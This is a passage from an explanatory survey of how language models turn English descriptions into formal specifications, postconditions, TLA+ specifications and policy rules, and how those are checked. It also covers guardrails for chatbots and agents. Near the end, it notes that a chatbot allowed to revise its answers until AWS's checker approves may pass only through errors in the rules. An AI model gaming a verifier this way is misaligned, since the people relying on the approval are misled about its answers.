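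A tool can repair a formula's form without getting its meaning right. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specially trained translator whose formulas had the correct form 93.7% of the time and the correct meaning 27.8% of the time. Its automatic checks also test that at least one trace satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. Of all its outputs, 86.2% passed every check, so at least 58% passed but had the wrong meaning.

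The gap also appears in TLA+, a language for describing how whole systems behave, which engineers at Amazon and Microsoft have used to check large distributed systems. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on writing TLA+ specifications from English descriptions. At best, 26.6% of runs produced text that the TLA+ parser accepted, and 8.6% produced a specification that passed TLC, the TLA+ model checker.

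These two headline figures come from different experiments, however. The table in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* gives results for 25 open-weight models on 26 test descriptions, with four ways of prompting:

| Prompting method | Runs | Passed the parser | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples | 650 | 173 (26.6%) | 0 |
| Progressive prompting | 650 | 162 (24.9%) | 56 (8.6%) |

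No specifications from the other two methods passed TLC either. Bisharat and colleagues conclude that only progressive prompting produces specifications with the correct meaning, but according to a note under the table, the zeros came from missing modules and conflicts between directories. Faults like these can stop TLC before it tests what a specification means, so the zeros are weak evidence about the other methods. With progressive prompting, about a third of the specifications that parsed also passed TLC.

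Even a specification that passes TLC may not match its English description, because TLC checks only that the system described has the properties listed in a configuration file. A specification of a system that does almost nothing could pass. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a larger test with 403 reference specifications that had passed a model checker, also found that every model was far better at writing valid TLA+ than correct TLA+, and that correctness fell sharply on harder tasks.

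### Results with newer models

Most of these figures come from models that their makers have since replaced, and newer ones seem to translate better. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, used gemini-3.1-pro-preview to write queries for a model checker about robots that deliver coffee, carry loads for people and work in a factory. Of its queries, 95.8% had the correct form and 77.8% had the correct meaning.

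The 24% and 78% results are not directly comparable. The queries behind the 78% were all for the probability that something happens within a time limit, so there was no nesting of "until" and "next" to get wrong. The test covered only three scenarios, with 72 reference queries, and the researchers gave the translator requirements they had written by hand. In a separate test, the same model had to extract the requirements from a longer description, and 81.8% of those it produced matched the hand-written ones fully or partly. In real use, errors from that stage would carry over into the translation.

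*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested contemporary models with only a few worked examples in the prompt and called their accuracy "already practically significant". A requirement's apparent complexity did not always predict how hard it was to translate. All the models translated one requirement rated hard without error, because its wording closely followed the structure of LTL. For another, they produced a formula that differed in meaning from the sentence but looked like an ordinary "if this, then that" rule, so an engineer could easily approve it.

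Complex logic seems to make a requirement hard to translate. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested several models on 1,475 formulas and found that success fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested. The length of the English text had a less consistent effect. A short sentence with a complicated meaning can therefore be more likely to be mistranslated than a long list of simple conditions.

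Errors in meaning are still common. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

Some developers now use a second language model to look for these errors. *Requirement Formalization using Large Language Models* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one to judge whether a translation keeps the meaning of the requirement, and Tagliaferro and colleagues include a similar judge. This saves the engineer's time and may catch plain mistranslations. But if the sentence is ambiguous, the judge has no more information than the translator, and both may settle on the same interpretation. Evidence from older language models suggests that they are not yet dependable judges of traces either. When Danso and colleagues tested their seven models on whether traces satisfied given formulas, the models wrongly rejected 22% of the satisfying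 traces and wrongly accepted 19% of the violating ones, even in the Python format, where they did best.

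## Program postconditions generated from descriptions

Like requirements about timing, descriptions of functions can be ambiguous. Programmers often describe a function in a single sentence, and even "remove duplicates from a list" has two reasonable meanings. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], leaving out the 2 because it appeared twice.

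A postcondition can settle which meaning applies. The example comes from Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, where the programmer wants [1, 3, 4]. GPT-4 wrote this postcondition in Python for that meaning:

```
assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)
```

This postcondition requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. For the other meaning, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that the result and the original contain the same number of distinct values. Lahiri uses the same example in *Intent Formalization* and adds to the first postcondition the requirement that every number occurring exactly once in the original also appear in the result.

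| Output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Equally many different numbers | Results occur once in the original | The same, with Lahiri's addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | accept | reject | reject |
| [1, 3, 4] | reject | accept | accept |
| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | accept | reject | reject |
| empty list | reject | accept | reject |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | reject | accept | accept |

The first two rows show that any of these postconditions would resolve the ambiguity, but all of them are too weak to define the function, as the other rows show. A function that returns its input unchanged satisfies the postcondition that counts distinct numbers, and even Lahiri's version accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate that was not in the input.

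Language models can also write postconditions from code alone, but then any bug in the code may become part of the specification. A description is separate evidence of what the programmer wanted, and it is easy to find. Endres and colleagues cite a survey of over 20,000 GitHub repositories, of which 98% contained natural-language documentation.

### Strong and correct postconditions

Endres and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the open model StarChat, all from 2023 or earlier. They used EvalPlus, a set of 164 Python problems, each with a description, a correct program and tests (775 on average). Each model wrote ten postconditions per problem for each of four prompts. Some prompts asked for a postcondition that covered the whole function, and others for a simple one that covered one aspect of it. Half of the prompts also included the correct program, but this did not significantly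 change how many postconditions were correct.

The researchers counted a postcondition as correct if the correct program satisfied it on every test. They used buggy programs to measure its strength. To get these, they had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem and another 200 with deliberate errors, then kept those that failed the tests in different ways. This left 4 to 233 buggy programs per problem, with a median of 55. The table gives the results for prompts that did not include the correct program.

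| Model and request | Correct postconditions | Buggy programs that a correct postcondition caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole function | 63% | 85% |
| GPT-4, one aspect | 77% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5, whole function | 46% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, one aspect | 55% | 55% |
| StarChat, whole function | 21% | 24% |
| StarChat, one aspect | 25% | 24% |

The two OpenAI models wrote correct postconditions more often when asked to cover less of a function's behavior, but those postconditions were weaker. In one problem, a function had to replace spaces with underscores and long runs of spaces with a dash. GPT-4's postcondition covering all of this was wrong. Its simple postcondition, that the result contains no spaces, was correct, but a function that deletes the spaces would also satisfy it.

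Endres and colleagues also classified 900 of GPT-4's simple postconditions by hand. Nearly half included a check on the result's type, such as whether it is a whole number, and these checks caught only 27% of the buggy programs on average. Equations between the result and another value caught 89%, but only 17.5% of the postconditions contained one.

### One in eight real bugs

Endres and colleagues then tried GPT-4 and StarChat on Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in Java projects with the code before and after each repair. They used 525 bugs, whose repairs changed 840 functions, and took the descriptions from the comments in the source files. They counted a postcondition as catching a bug if, with the postcondition in place, the repaired function passed all the tests and the buggy function failed at least one.

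The models caught 64 of the 525 bugs. One of these bugs was in a function that wraps text to a given width. The comment defined the width as the number of characters per line, but the function sometimes produced longer lines. GPT-4, which had not seen the code, wrote a postcondition that no line may exceed the width.

The researchers compared this with Daikon, which infers invariants from program runs, on 101 bugs that the language models or another tool, TOGA, had caught. Only three of Daikon's postconditions separated the buggy version from the repaired one, and two of those were wrong. For instance, Daikon inferred that a function always returns approximately 1.0 or 1.5 because the function had returned only those values in the tests. The comparison leaves out any bugs that only Daikon would have caught.

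The one-in-eight figure combines results from both models, with two prompts and ten attempts per prompt, for up to 40 postconditions per function. The best combination of model and prompt, GPT-4 with the buggy code included, caught 47 bugs (9%). GPT-4 caught 35 when given only the comments and surrounding code.

The researchers could discard wrong postconditions because they had the repaired program, but a developer looking for an unknown bug has only the buggy one. In GPT-4's best setting, 73% of the postconditions compiled and 39% were correct according to the tests, so nearly half of those that compiled were wrong. Each of these would fail on some test of the repaired function, and most would probably fail on the buggy function too. For each failure, the developer would have to work out whether the program or the postcondition was wrong, as with the false alarms from mined rules.

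The models' training data may also have included the projects. Endres and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that neither dataset contains postconditions for the models to copy.

### Testing a specification instead of a program

Endres and colleagues could run their postconditions because these were ordinary Python or Java code. Specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, cannot always be run, because they can contain statements about infinitely many values. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) proposed a way to test these specifications. The method needs only tests that pair an input with its expected output, not a correct program or buggy ones.

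A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every expected output. To measure completeness, Lahiri's software alters the expected outputs, asks the Dafny verifier about each altered one, and computes

completeness = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

The best-known example is GPT-4's specification for a function that finds the shared elements of two lists. It requires the result to contain only elements that are in both lists, with no repeats. Misu and colleagues, who collected the specifications, had reviewed this one by hand and labelled it strong.

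One test has the inputs [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] and the expected output [4, 5]. The software alters a list by dropping an element or inserting a random one. Suppose it produces these five altered outputs:

| Output | In both lists? | Free of repeats? | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5], as expected | yes | yes | accepts |
| [4] | yes | yes | accepts |
| [5] | yes | yes | accepts |
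| [4, 5, 8] | no | yes | rejects |
| [9, 4, 5] | no | yes | rejects |
| [4, 4, 5] | yes | no | rejects |

The specification accepts the expected output, so it is sound on this test. It rejects three of the five altered outputs, so its completeness is 0.6, as Lahiri reports. It accepts even an empty list because it never requires the result to include all the shared elements. Changing "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" to "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists" fixes this. The new version rejects all five altered outputs and scores 1.

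Lahiri applied the method to 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. For many of the others, the software could not process the specification or the verifier could not complete the proofs. For example, proving that 97 is prime requires trying every smaller number as a divisor, which the verifier does not do by itself. With a few exceptions, the specifications labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it.

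The exceptions included at least two other specifications that reviewers had wrongly called strong. One was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification only required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so a million would be an acceptable answer for [1, 2, 3]. The other was for a function that removes the elements of one list from another, and it did not require the function to keep the remaining elements.

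Three more specifications labelled strong failed the soundness check because of mistakes in the tests, although their labels were right. Misu and colleagues had copied the expected outputs by hand from an earlier dataset, and one test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. Lahiri counts two such cases in *Intent Formalization* and describes them as inconsistent specifications. The 2024 paper lists three and explains that the mistakes were in the tests.

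### The burden on the tests

Testing can expose a weak specification that experts have approved, but the scores are only as good as the tests and the alterations.

One weakness is that the tests may cover too few cases. Suppose someone asks for the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. The answer could be [2] or [2, 2], and the specification's ban on repeats is right only if the user wants [2]. None of the collection's three tests for this function has an input with a repeated number, so the ban passes all three whichever answer the user wants. Endres and colleagues measured the effect of having too few tests by scoring GPT-4's postconditions with the smaller set that EvalPlus had replaced. Among the problems where at least one of GPT-4's ten attempts seemed correct, 7% were false successes. With the larger set, they found false successes on only one problem.

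The score also depends on which alterations the software chooses. There are only two ways to drop one element from [4, 5], so at least three of any five different altered outputs must be insertions, and the shared-elements specification rejects all insertions. Its score on that test is therefore at least 0.6, and it is 1 if all five are insertions. If the expected output had ten elements, all five alterations could be omissions, and the specification would then score 0.

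Ideally, the alterations would resemble programmers' mistakes. *MutDafny* (2025) looks for weak Dafny specifications by making small changes to programs, starting from 147 types of change that other researchers had proposed for six programming languages. Endres and colleagues argue that small changes to a correct program miss many realistic bugs, since a programmer who misunderstands a task may write a completely different program, so they had a language model write buggy solutions from scratch. The solutions that were wrong by accident were harder to catch. GPT-4's simple postconditions caught 40% of them, compared with 52% of the full set, which also included solutions with deliberate errors. A completeness score based on artificial errors can therefore make a specification look stronger than it is.

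Finally, someone has to confirm that the expected outputs are right. The miscopied cube was easy to spot because everyone agrees on the cube of 5. But if a tester expects "remove duplicates" to keep one copy of each number and the user does not, the method will mark the user's preferred specification as unsound, and they cannot settle the disagreement by calculation.

### Asking programmers about tests

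If the expected outputs matter so much, the user could check those instead of a formula. TiCoder, a tool by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, does this before it shows the user any code:

1. A language model writes many candidate programs and tests from the user's description.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly.
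3. The user says whether the test's output is right, wrong or undefined.
4. TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the answer. It can then ask about another test.

For example, a user might want a function that recognises two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder could show the user a test in which the function returns "true" for "aa_bb_cc". If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards every program that returns "true" for that string. The tests work like the distinguishing traces in the robot examples, and the ones the user approves remain as a small, partial specification.

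The even split does not always lead to a useful question. In one problem, the highest-ranked test gave the function an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The correct program crashed too, because it divides by the length of the list. The right answer was therefore "undefined", and TiCoder could not discard anything.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 people on three short Python tasks. Each task came with five programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had made. Participants had to decide which program, if any, was correct. Some saw all five programs immediately. Others first judged two tests, or supplied the missing outputs of two tests, and then saw only the programs consistent with their answers.

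| | No tests | Judged tests | Supplied outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, while the improvement to 64% was not. Both groups that used tests reported lower mental load, and the differences in time were too small to be significant.

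The study had only 15 participants. Lahiri describes them as professional developers, but the study's table lists nine of them as academics. Each person was supposed to use each of the three methods once, which would give 15 results per method. The published averages fit 6 out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17 better than they fit equal groups of 15, so the groups may have been slightly uneven.

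The conditions also favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose the tests in advance so that correct answers would remove one or two faulty programs and never the correct one. People who judged tests therefore had only three or four programs left to compare, and the study cannot show how much of the gain came from this shorter list rather than from a clearer idea of the task. Participants also worked from a written description, which they could ask the interviewer to explain, rather than from intentions of their own.

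In one task, the form of the question seemed to affect people's answers. The function had to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw this test with the output 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Some of the people who approved 0 might also have approved 3, and Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people may not always notice a wrong output. In another task, though, both tests had wrong outputs, and everyone who judged them noticed.

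One wrong answer eliminates every correct candidate, as with Roy and Huang's learner, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question.

They also ran TiCoder on hundreds of problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set, the first program that GPT-4 suggested was correct 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. For about 13% of the problems, none of the model's 100 candidates was correct.

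### Building a specification in parts

Postconditions for harder tasks can be long, and language models often get part of them wrong. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) gives an example from competitive programming. A rectangular field contains walls, and a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column. The program must report whether one bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to put it.

Lee and Heo used the approach of Endres and colleagues as a baseline. When they asked for the whole postcondition at once, the result contained errors. The simple version required only that the bomb be inside the field if the program reports that a solution exists, so a program that always outputs "impossible" satisfies it.

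Their system, Expecto, first has a language model write an outline in a formal language based on Dafny's. The outline requires that if the answer is "possible", the bomb's position is valid and destroys all the walls, and if the answer is "impossible", no valid position does so. The outline still describes "valid" and "destroys all the walls" in English. The model then formalises each separately and can introduce further parts, such as a definition of a wall.

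After each step, Expecto checks the unfinished specification against any examples that came with the description. It treats the missing parts as unknowns and uses a solver to check whether they could be filled in so that the specification accepts the example. Suppose the model numbers the rows from 0 and defines a valid row as 0 ≤ x < n, where n is the number of rows. The task numbers them from 1, and its example has a single-cell field with the bomb in row 1. The specification would then require 1 < 1. No definition of the missing parts can make this true, so Expecto sends the error back to the model.

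This example happens to test the numbering well. In a field with two rows and two columns, the wrong definition would accept a bomb in row 1 and column 1, since 1 < 2. The error could then remain in the finished specification, which would reject correct answers that put the bomb in the last row. Checking early makes errors easier to repair, but it finds only those that an example exposes.

On two sets of programming problems, Expecto produced 1.20 to 2.81 times as many correct specifications as methods that write the whole specification at once. On Defects4J, it produced 3.0 to 7.0 times as many correct specifications that detect bugs. These ratios support dividing the work, although a large ratio can come from a low baseline. Lee and Heo also argue that people can easily check a specification against their intent when it is split into small parts. This is plausible for a definition such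 as "the row is between 1 and n", but the capture-the-flag experiments give reason to doubt that people will notice everything the combined parts allow.

### Why only the user can settle correctness

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for a specification because the intent exists only in the user's head. Tests, reference programs and expert labels substitute for the user's judgement and are useful to the extent that they agree with it.

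Software can find many faulty specifications without asking anyone, by showing that a specification contradicts itself or rejects an output the user has already approved. But these checks can't show that a specification is right. One that passes them may still express the meaning of "remove duplicates" that the user did not intend, because only the user's preference determines which meaning is right.

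A more serious difficulty is that users are unreliable. Lahiri's postcondition for "remove duplicates" accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], which suggests that even a specialist who knows exactly what he wants can fail to specify it completely. He proposes that tools ask users only a few concrete questions where likely interpretations differ, chosen so that each answer settles as much as possible.

He considers this urgent because developers increasingly let AI agents write whole features and accept the code with little or no review. The developer may then never see where an agent chose between two meanings.

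### Agreement among three versions

Some researchers try to reduce the need for human checks by comparing several versions of the same intent. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) takes a program, an English description and a formal specification, and accepts them only if all three agree. Of its six checks, one is an ordinary proof that the program satisfies the specification. The other five have GPT-4 rebuild one version from another and compare the result with the original.

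| GPT-4 starts from | GPT-4 writes | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|
| specification | code | run both programs on five inputs |
| description | code | run both programs on five inputs |
| description | specification | prove with Dafny that the two are equivalent |
| specification | description | ask GPT-4 if the two mean the same |
| code | description | ask GPT-4 if the two mean the same |

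The researchers wrote 60 short textbook programs in Dafny, with matching descriptions and specifications, and made four faulty variants of each. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct examples with one attempt per check and 52 (87%) with ten. It rejected all 240 faulty variants. On 33 suitable programs from Misu and colleagues' collection, it accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine. Six of the nine were faulty, most of them because the description contradicted the specification's precondition.

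This is a good filter, but some of its checks caught far more than others. In 60 of the variants, the researchers had weakened only the specification. Rebuilding the code from the weakened specification should have exposed the gap, but with ten attempts this check rejected only 16 of them. GPT-4 probably inferred the intended specification and wrote the normal program anyway. Rebuilding the specification from the description exposed all 60. Clover therefore depends heavily on a correct, precise description.

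Sun and colleagues require a description that allows only one output for each input, and they excluded two programs from the outside collection because their descriptions did not. "Remove duplicates" would not qualify. If someone used it anyway, GPT-4 might interpret it the same way every time it rebuilt the code or the specification, and all six checks could pass without revealing the ambiguity.

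The three versions can also share a mistake even when the description is clear. Suppose a user wants every copy of a repeated number removed, but a language model writes a description that says to keep one copy, along with a program and a specification that do the same. All three agree, so Clover should accept them. Sun and colleagues left out variants that changed all three versions because, they note, if the changes are consistent with each other, the result is a correct example of a different task. That is reasonable for a test of consistency, but a user who wanted the original task would still get the wrong program.

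The shared mistake is most likely when one model produces all three versions from the same short request. It is less likely when the versions come from independent sources, for example when the user writes the description and a different team writes the specification, unless both misunderstand the user in the same way.

Lahiri's 2024 paper describes a task in Misu and colleagues' collection to remove every element that has duplicates. GPT-4 wrote a specification that instead keeps one copy of each. The collection retained only programs that the verifier had proved to satisfy their specifications, so the code had the same error. The specification failed the tests because their expected outputs came from people who understood the task correctly.

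## Rules for AI systems drafted from written policies

Most organisations have written rules on matters such as refunds and parental leave, and a chatbot that answers questions about these rules should not contradict them. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that turns a policy document into logical rules and tests a chatbot's answers against them.

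Software can test a program's output directly, but a chatbot's answer is in ordinary language and must be translated into a formal language before software can check it. Language models translate the policy once and then translate every question and answer, and they can make mistakes in either step.

### From a document to rules

An, Bayless and colleagues, mostly from Amazon, describe the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The software splits the document into passages, and a language model looks for statements that it can formalise. For each one, the model writes rules and the variables they need, with an English description of each variable. If a rule is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. The software then combines the rules from all the passages and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A 274-page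 document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example of a rule:

(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

Under this rule, an employee who works full-time and has been with the company for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. The rule has no temporal operators, and its variables serve as atomic propositions, although some hold numbers.

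A logic solver compares each answer with the rules and returns one of four main verdicts:

- Valid: the rules and the facts in the conversation prove the answer.
- Invalid: they prove that the answer is false.
- Satisfiable: they prove neither.
- Impossible: the facts contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other.

The differences matter when someone repairs a faulty policy. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* considers a policy that wrongly grants leave to all full-time employees. Suppose a chatbot tells a full-time employee with three months of service that she is eligible. The verdict should be "invalid", but the faulty rule makes it "valid". AWS suggests either adding a rule that denies leave to people with 12 months of service or less, or adding the 12-month condition to the existing rule. Working through the logic shows that neither repair is enough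 by itself.

| Rules in the policy | Verdict on "you are eligible" |
|---|---|
| Full-time → eligible | valid |
| Full-time → eligible; full-time and 12 months or less → not eligible | impossible |
| Full-time and more than 12 months → eligible | satisfiable |
| Full-time and more than 12 months → eligible; full-time and 12 months or less → not eligible | invalid |

With the condition alone, the policy is too weak to determine what happens to new employees. AWS lets applications show customers a "satisfiable" answer with a warning that it may be incomplete, so the employee could still receive the wrong answer.

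The last row contains another error. The same AWS page describes the company's requirement as "12+ months", but both rules require more than 12 months. An employee who asks on her first anniversary therefore qualifies under the English policy but not under the formal one. The discount function had the same kind of error, using `>` instead of `>=`.

### How the policy's author checks the rules

AWS expects someone who knows the policy to review the rules before they are used. The reviewer can read them in the solver's notation or in structured English, which the software produces from fixed templates so that no language model can alter the meaning. A fidelity report links every rule to sentences in the document and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. This helps reviewers find missing or distorted rules, but it cannot resolve ambiguities in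 the document itself.

The author can also judge examples. According to AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, the software generates situations that the rules allow, such as a full-time employee with three months' service who is eligible for leave. The author clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down and can explain what is wrong, and the software then proposes changes to the rules. As with the robot learner's questions, success depends on seeing the right example. An employee with exactly 12 months' service would expose the boundary error, but one with three or 30 months would not.

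Seeing what a policy allows seems to help reviewers, as in the experiments with PICK. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested a tool that describes exactly which requests an access-control policy allows. A language model simplifies the description, and the tool rejects the simpler version if it differs too much from the exact one. When people reviewed changes to policies, their accuracy on the hardest part of the task rose from 39% to 93% with the tool. This figure does not apply to Amazon's service, which works differently.

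The author can also write tests, each with a question, an answer and the expected verdict. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) reports that since June 2026 the service can work out which policy changes would make the tests pass. This saves work, but it turns the tests into training data, so only new tests can show whether the adjusted rules are right in other cases.

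### Translating an answer

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and claims. The solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree, or the service reports that the translation is ambiguous.

In an example from An and colleagues, a park charges $50 for admission and 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount incurs a $10 fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the price with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. Visitors also pay a 10% tax on whatever they spend. An older visitor with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can get in during the low season, and it says no.

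The chatbot seems to be right if she uses no credits, since she would pay $35.75, but using $15 of credits brings the total to about $35.34. The service returned "satisfiable" and gave one scenario in which she gets in and one in which she does not. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had judged the chatbot's answer valid.

The solver's result is reliable only if the translation is right. AWS warns that a model may translate "2 years" as `tenureMonths = 2` instead of 24, and the service would then not approve a correct answer about parental leave. The remedy is to state in the variable's description that years must be converted to months. Requiring three models to agree on the translation catches many errors, but not one that all three make.

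A wrong translation can also go unnoticed when it doesn't change the verdict. If a model turned 18 months into 180, the employee would still be eligible and the test would still pass. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI agents' actions, cites research on detecting such errors.

AWS advises people to check the translation first when a test fails. If it gave every variable the right value, the fault is in the rules. The generated situations involve no translation, so they test only the rules, while question-and-answer tests cover both. An error in the rules affects everyone whose case it covers until someone fixes it, whereas a translation error may disappear when the customer rephrases the question.

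It can be hard to tell the two apart from outside. The consultancy tecRacer tested the service on a fictional company that insures people against mythical creatures. In tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025), an answer about 51 zombies was "valid" in one run and "translation ambiguous" in another. tecRacer describes the data as identical, but the printed questions differ by one word ("hold" and "held").

More worryingly, the service returned "satisfiable" for a chatbot's answer that should have been "invalid". The chatbot had answered that a customer was covered for five vampires and ten zombies kept together, but the company's rules do not allow vampires and zombies in the same coverage area, and they limit cover to four vampires per household. One of the extracted rules prohibits keeping the creatures together but does not mention cover, so a missing link between the variables for permission and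 cover could explain the verdict. A translation that left out the number of vampires could also have contributed.

### What "99%" measures

Amazon's claim about the service's accuracy has changed. The launch announcement, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), did not define "verification accuracy". Three months later, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses".

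An and colleagues took questions about policy documents with human-written answers and created faulty answers by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or combining contradictory conditions. The service checked 377 correct answers and 186 faulty ones three times each, using rules that nobody had reviewed.

| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

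They define soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

which here is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The service would not be sound in Lahiri's sense, because it did not approve 85% of the correct answers. Its recall, the share of correct answers that it approved, was only 14.9%, and "accuracy at detecting correct responses" sounds like a description of recall. In the ordinary sense of accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, the service scored 42.4%.

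A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67% on this test, because two thirds of the answers were correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards a refusal to approve. They chose it because companies want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval, and they argue that a human can deal with the answers the service does not approve. A customer who has just received an approved answer would instead want to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. In this test, 10 of the 179 approved answers (5.6%) were wrong.

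Comparison with other methods makes it unclear how much of the service's caution comes from logic. With a single translation, the service wrongly approved 27 answers and correctly approved 317. Three language models that read the policy without any formal rules, and had to agree on a verdict, wrongly approved 30 and correctly approved 366. The service's advantage in soundness appeared mainly when its three translations also had to agree. Formal rules do, however, let the service show which rules led to a verdict and let a person correct them.

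Human review helped in a small case study of an airline's refund policy. The policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The language model had written the general rule without the exceptions. The result for a test question about such a passenger was "impossible", and it included the two conflicting rules, so the reviewers could find the error.

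The reviewers also had to settle questions that the document leaves open, such as whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim a refund for a five-hour delay. The review took several hours. Recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the test included only 18 answers that the service should not have approved, and zero errors out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The reviewers had also used about two thirds of the tests while correcting the rules.

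Companies can let a chatbot revise its answers until the service approves them. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. However, the service itself judged which answers were valid, and repeated attempts give a chatbot more chances to produce an answer that passes only because of an error in the rules. When An and colleagues ran up to ten rounds on their main test set, the service approved 23.6% of the final answers. Their figures imply that a panel of three language models disagreed with about 43% of those approvals. The panel often rejects correct answers, so this does not show how many approvals were wrong.

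### Rules that a language model writes for agents

Other systems apply rules to what an AI agent does, such as deleting a file or moving a robot's arm. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026) presents a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. For example, when a banking agent tries to make a transfer, a rule could check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm.

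Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for robots that do household tasks. These rules erred mostly by being too weak. They identified 70.96% of hazardous behaviour (recall), and 95.56% of the behaviour they flagged was hazardous (precision). The model's rules for coding agents identified 87.26% of risky code, and its rules for self-driving vehicles prevented them from breaking traffic laws in five of eight scenarios. The researchers' hand-written rules did better, eliminating all hazardous actions in the household tasks and keeping the vehicles within the law every time.

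One can also measure whether the rules are correct, rather than what they catch. *Doc2Spec* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract rules from the documentation of software interfaces. The model chooses its own hypothesis class by first designing a small formal language for the document, with terms for the things it describes and their properties, and then writing the rules in it. On the documentation for ERC-20, a standard for digital tokens, the rules had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.65.

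Precision and recall measure different errors in each of these systems, because the systems look for different things.

| System | What it tries to find | Imperfect precision means | Imperfect recall means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | correct answers | it approves wrong answers | it does not approve correct answers |
| AgentSpec | hazardous behaviour | it raises false alarms | it misses hazards |
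| Doc2Spec | rules stated in a document | it writes wrong rules | it leaves out rules |

Low recall thus means something different for each system. For Amazon's service it means the service is too strict, which is inconvenient, while for AgentSpec it means the rules are too weak, which is dangerous. A buyer therefore can't compare the two by recall alone.

Scores for the rules don't reliably predict how well they work. When Xia and colleagues used their ERC-20 rules to check real programs, they found 101 violations with one false alarm but missed 38. The rules for ERC-1155, another token standard, scored higher, with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.87. They found all five violations but raised 30 false alarms. A single wrong rule can cause many false alarms if many programs contain the code it forbids, and a missing rule affects the results only if a program breaks it.

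Running the rules as a program does not make them more accurate. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which enforces logical rules on the tools that agents use, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". It recommends testing the rules on scenarios written by other people, and running the tests on deliberately altered rules to see whether the tests detect the changes.

### Facts that need a judgement

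A correct rule can still give a wrong answer if it is applied to wrong facts. A company can look up an employee's start date in its records, but Amazon's service takes its premises from the conversation. If a part-time employee writes that she works full-time, the service counts the answer "you are eligible" as valid because it follows from the rules and what she wrote.

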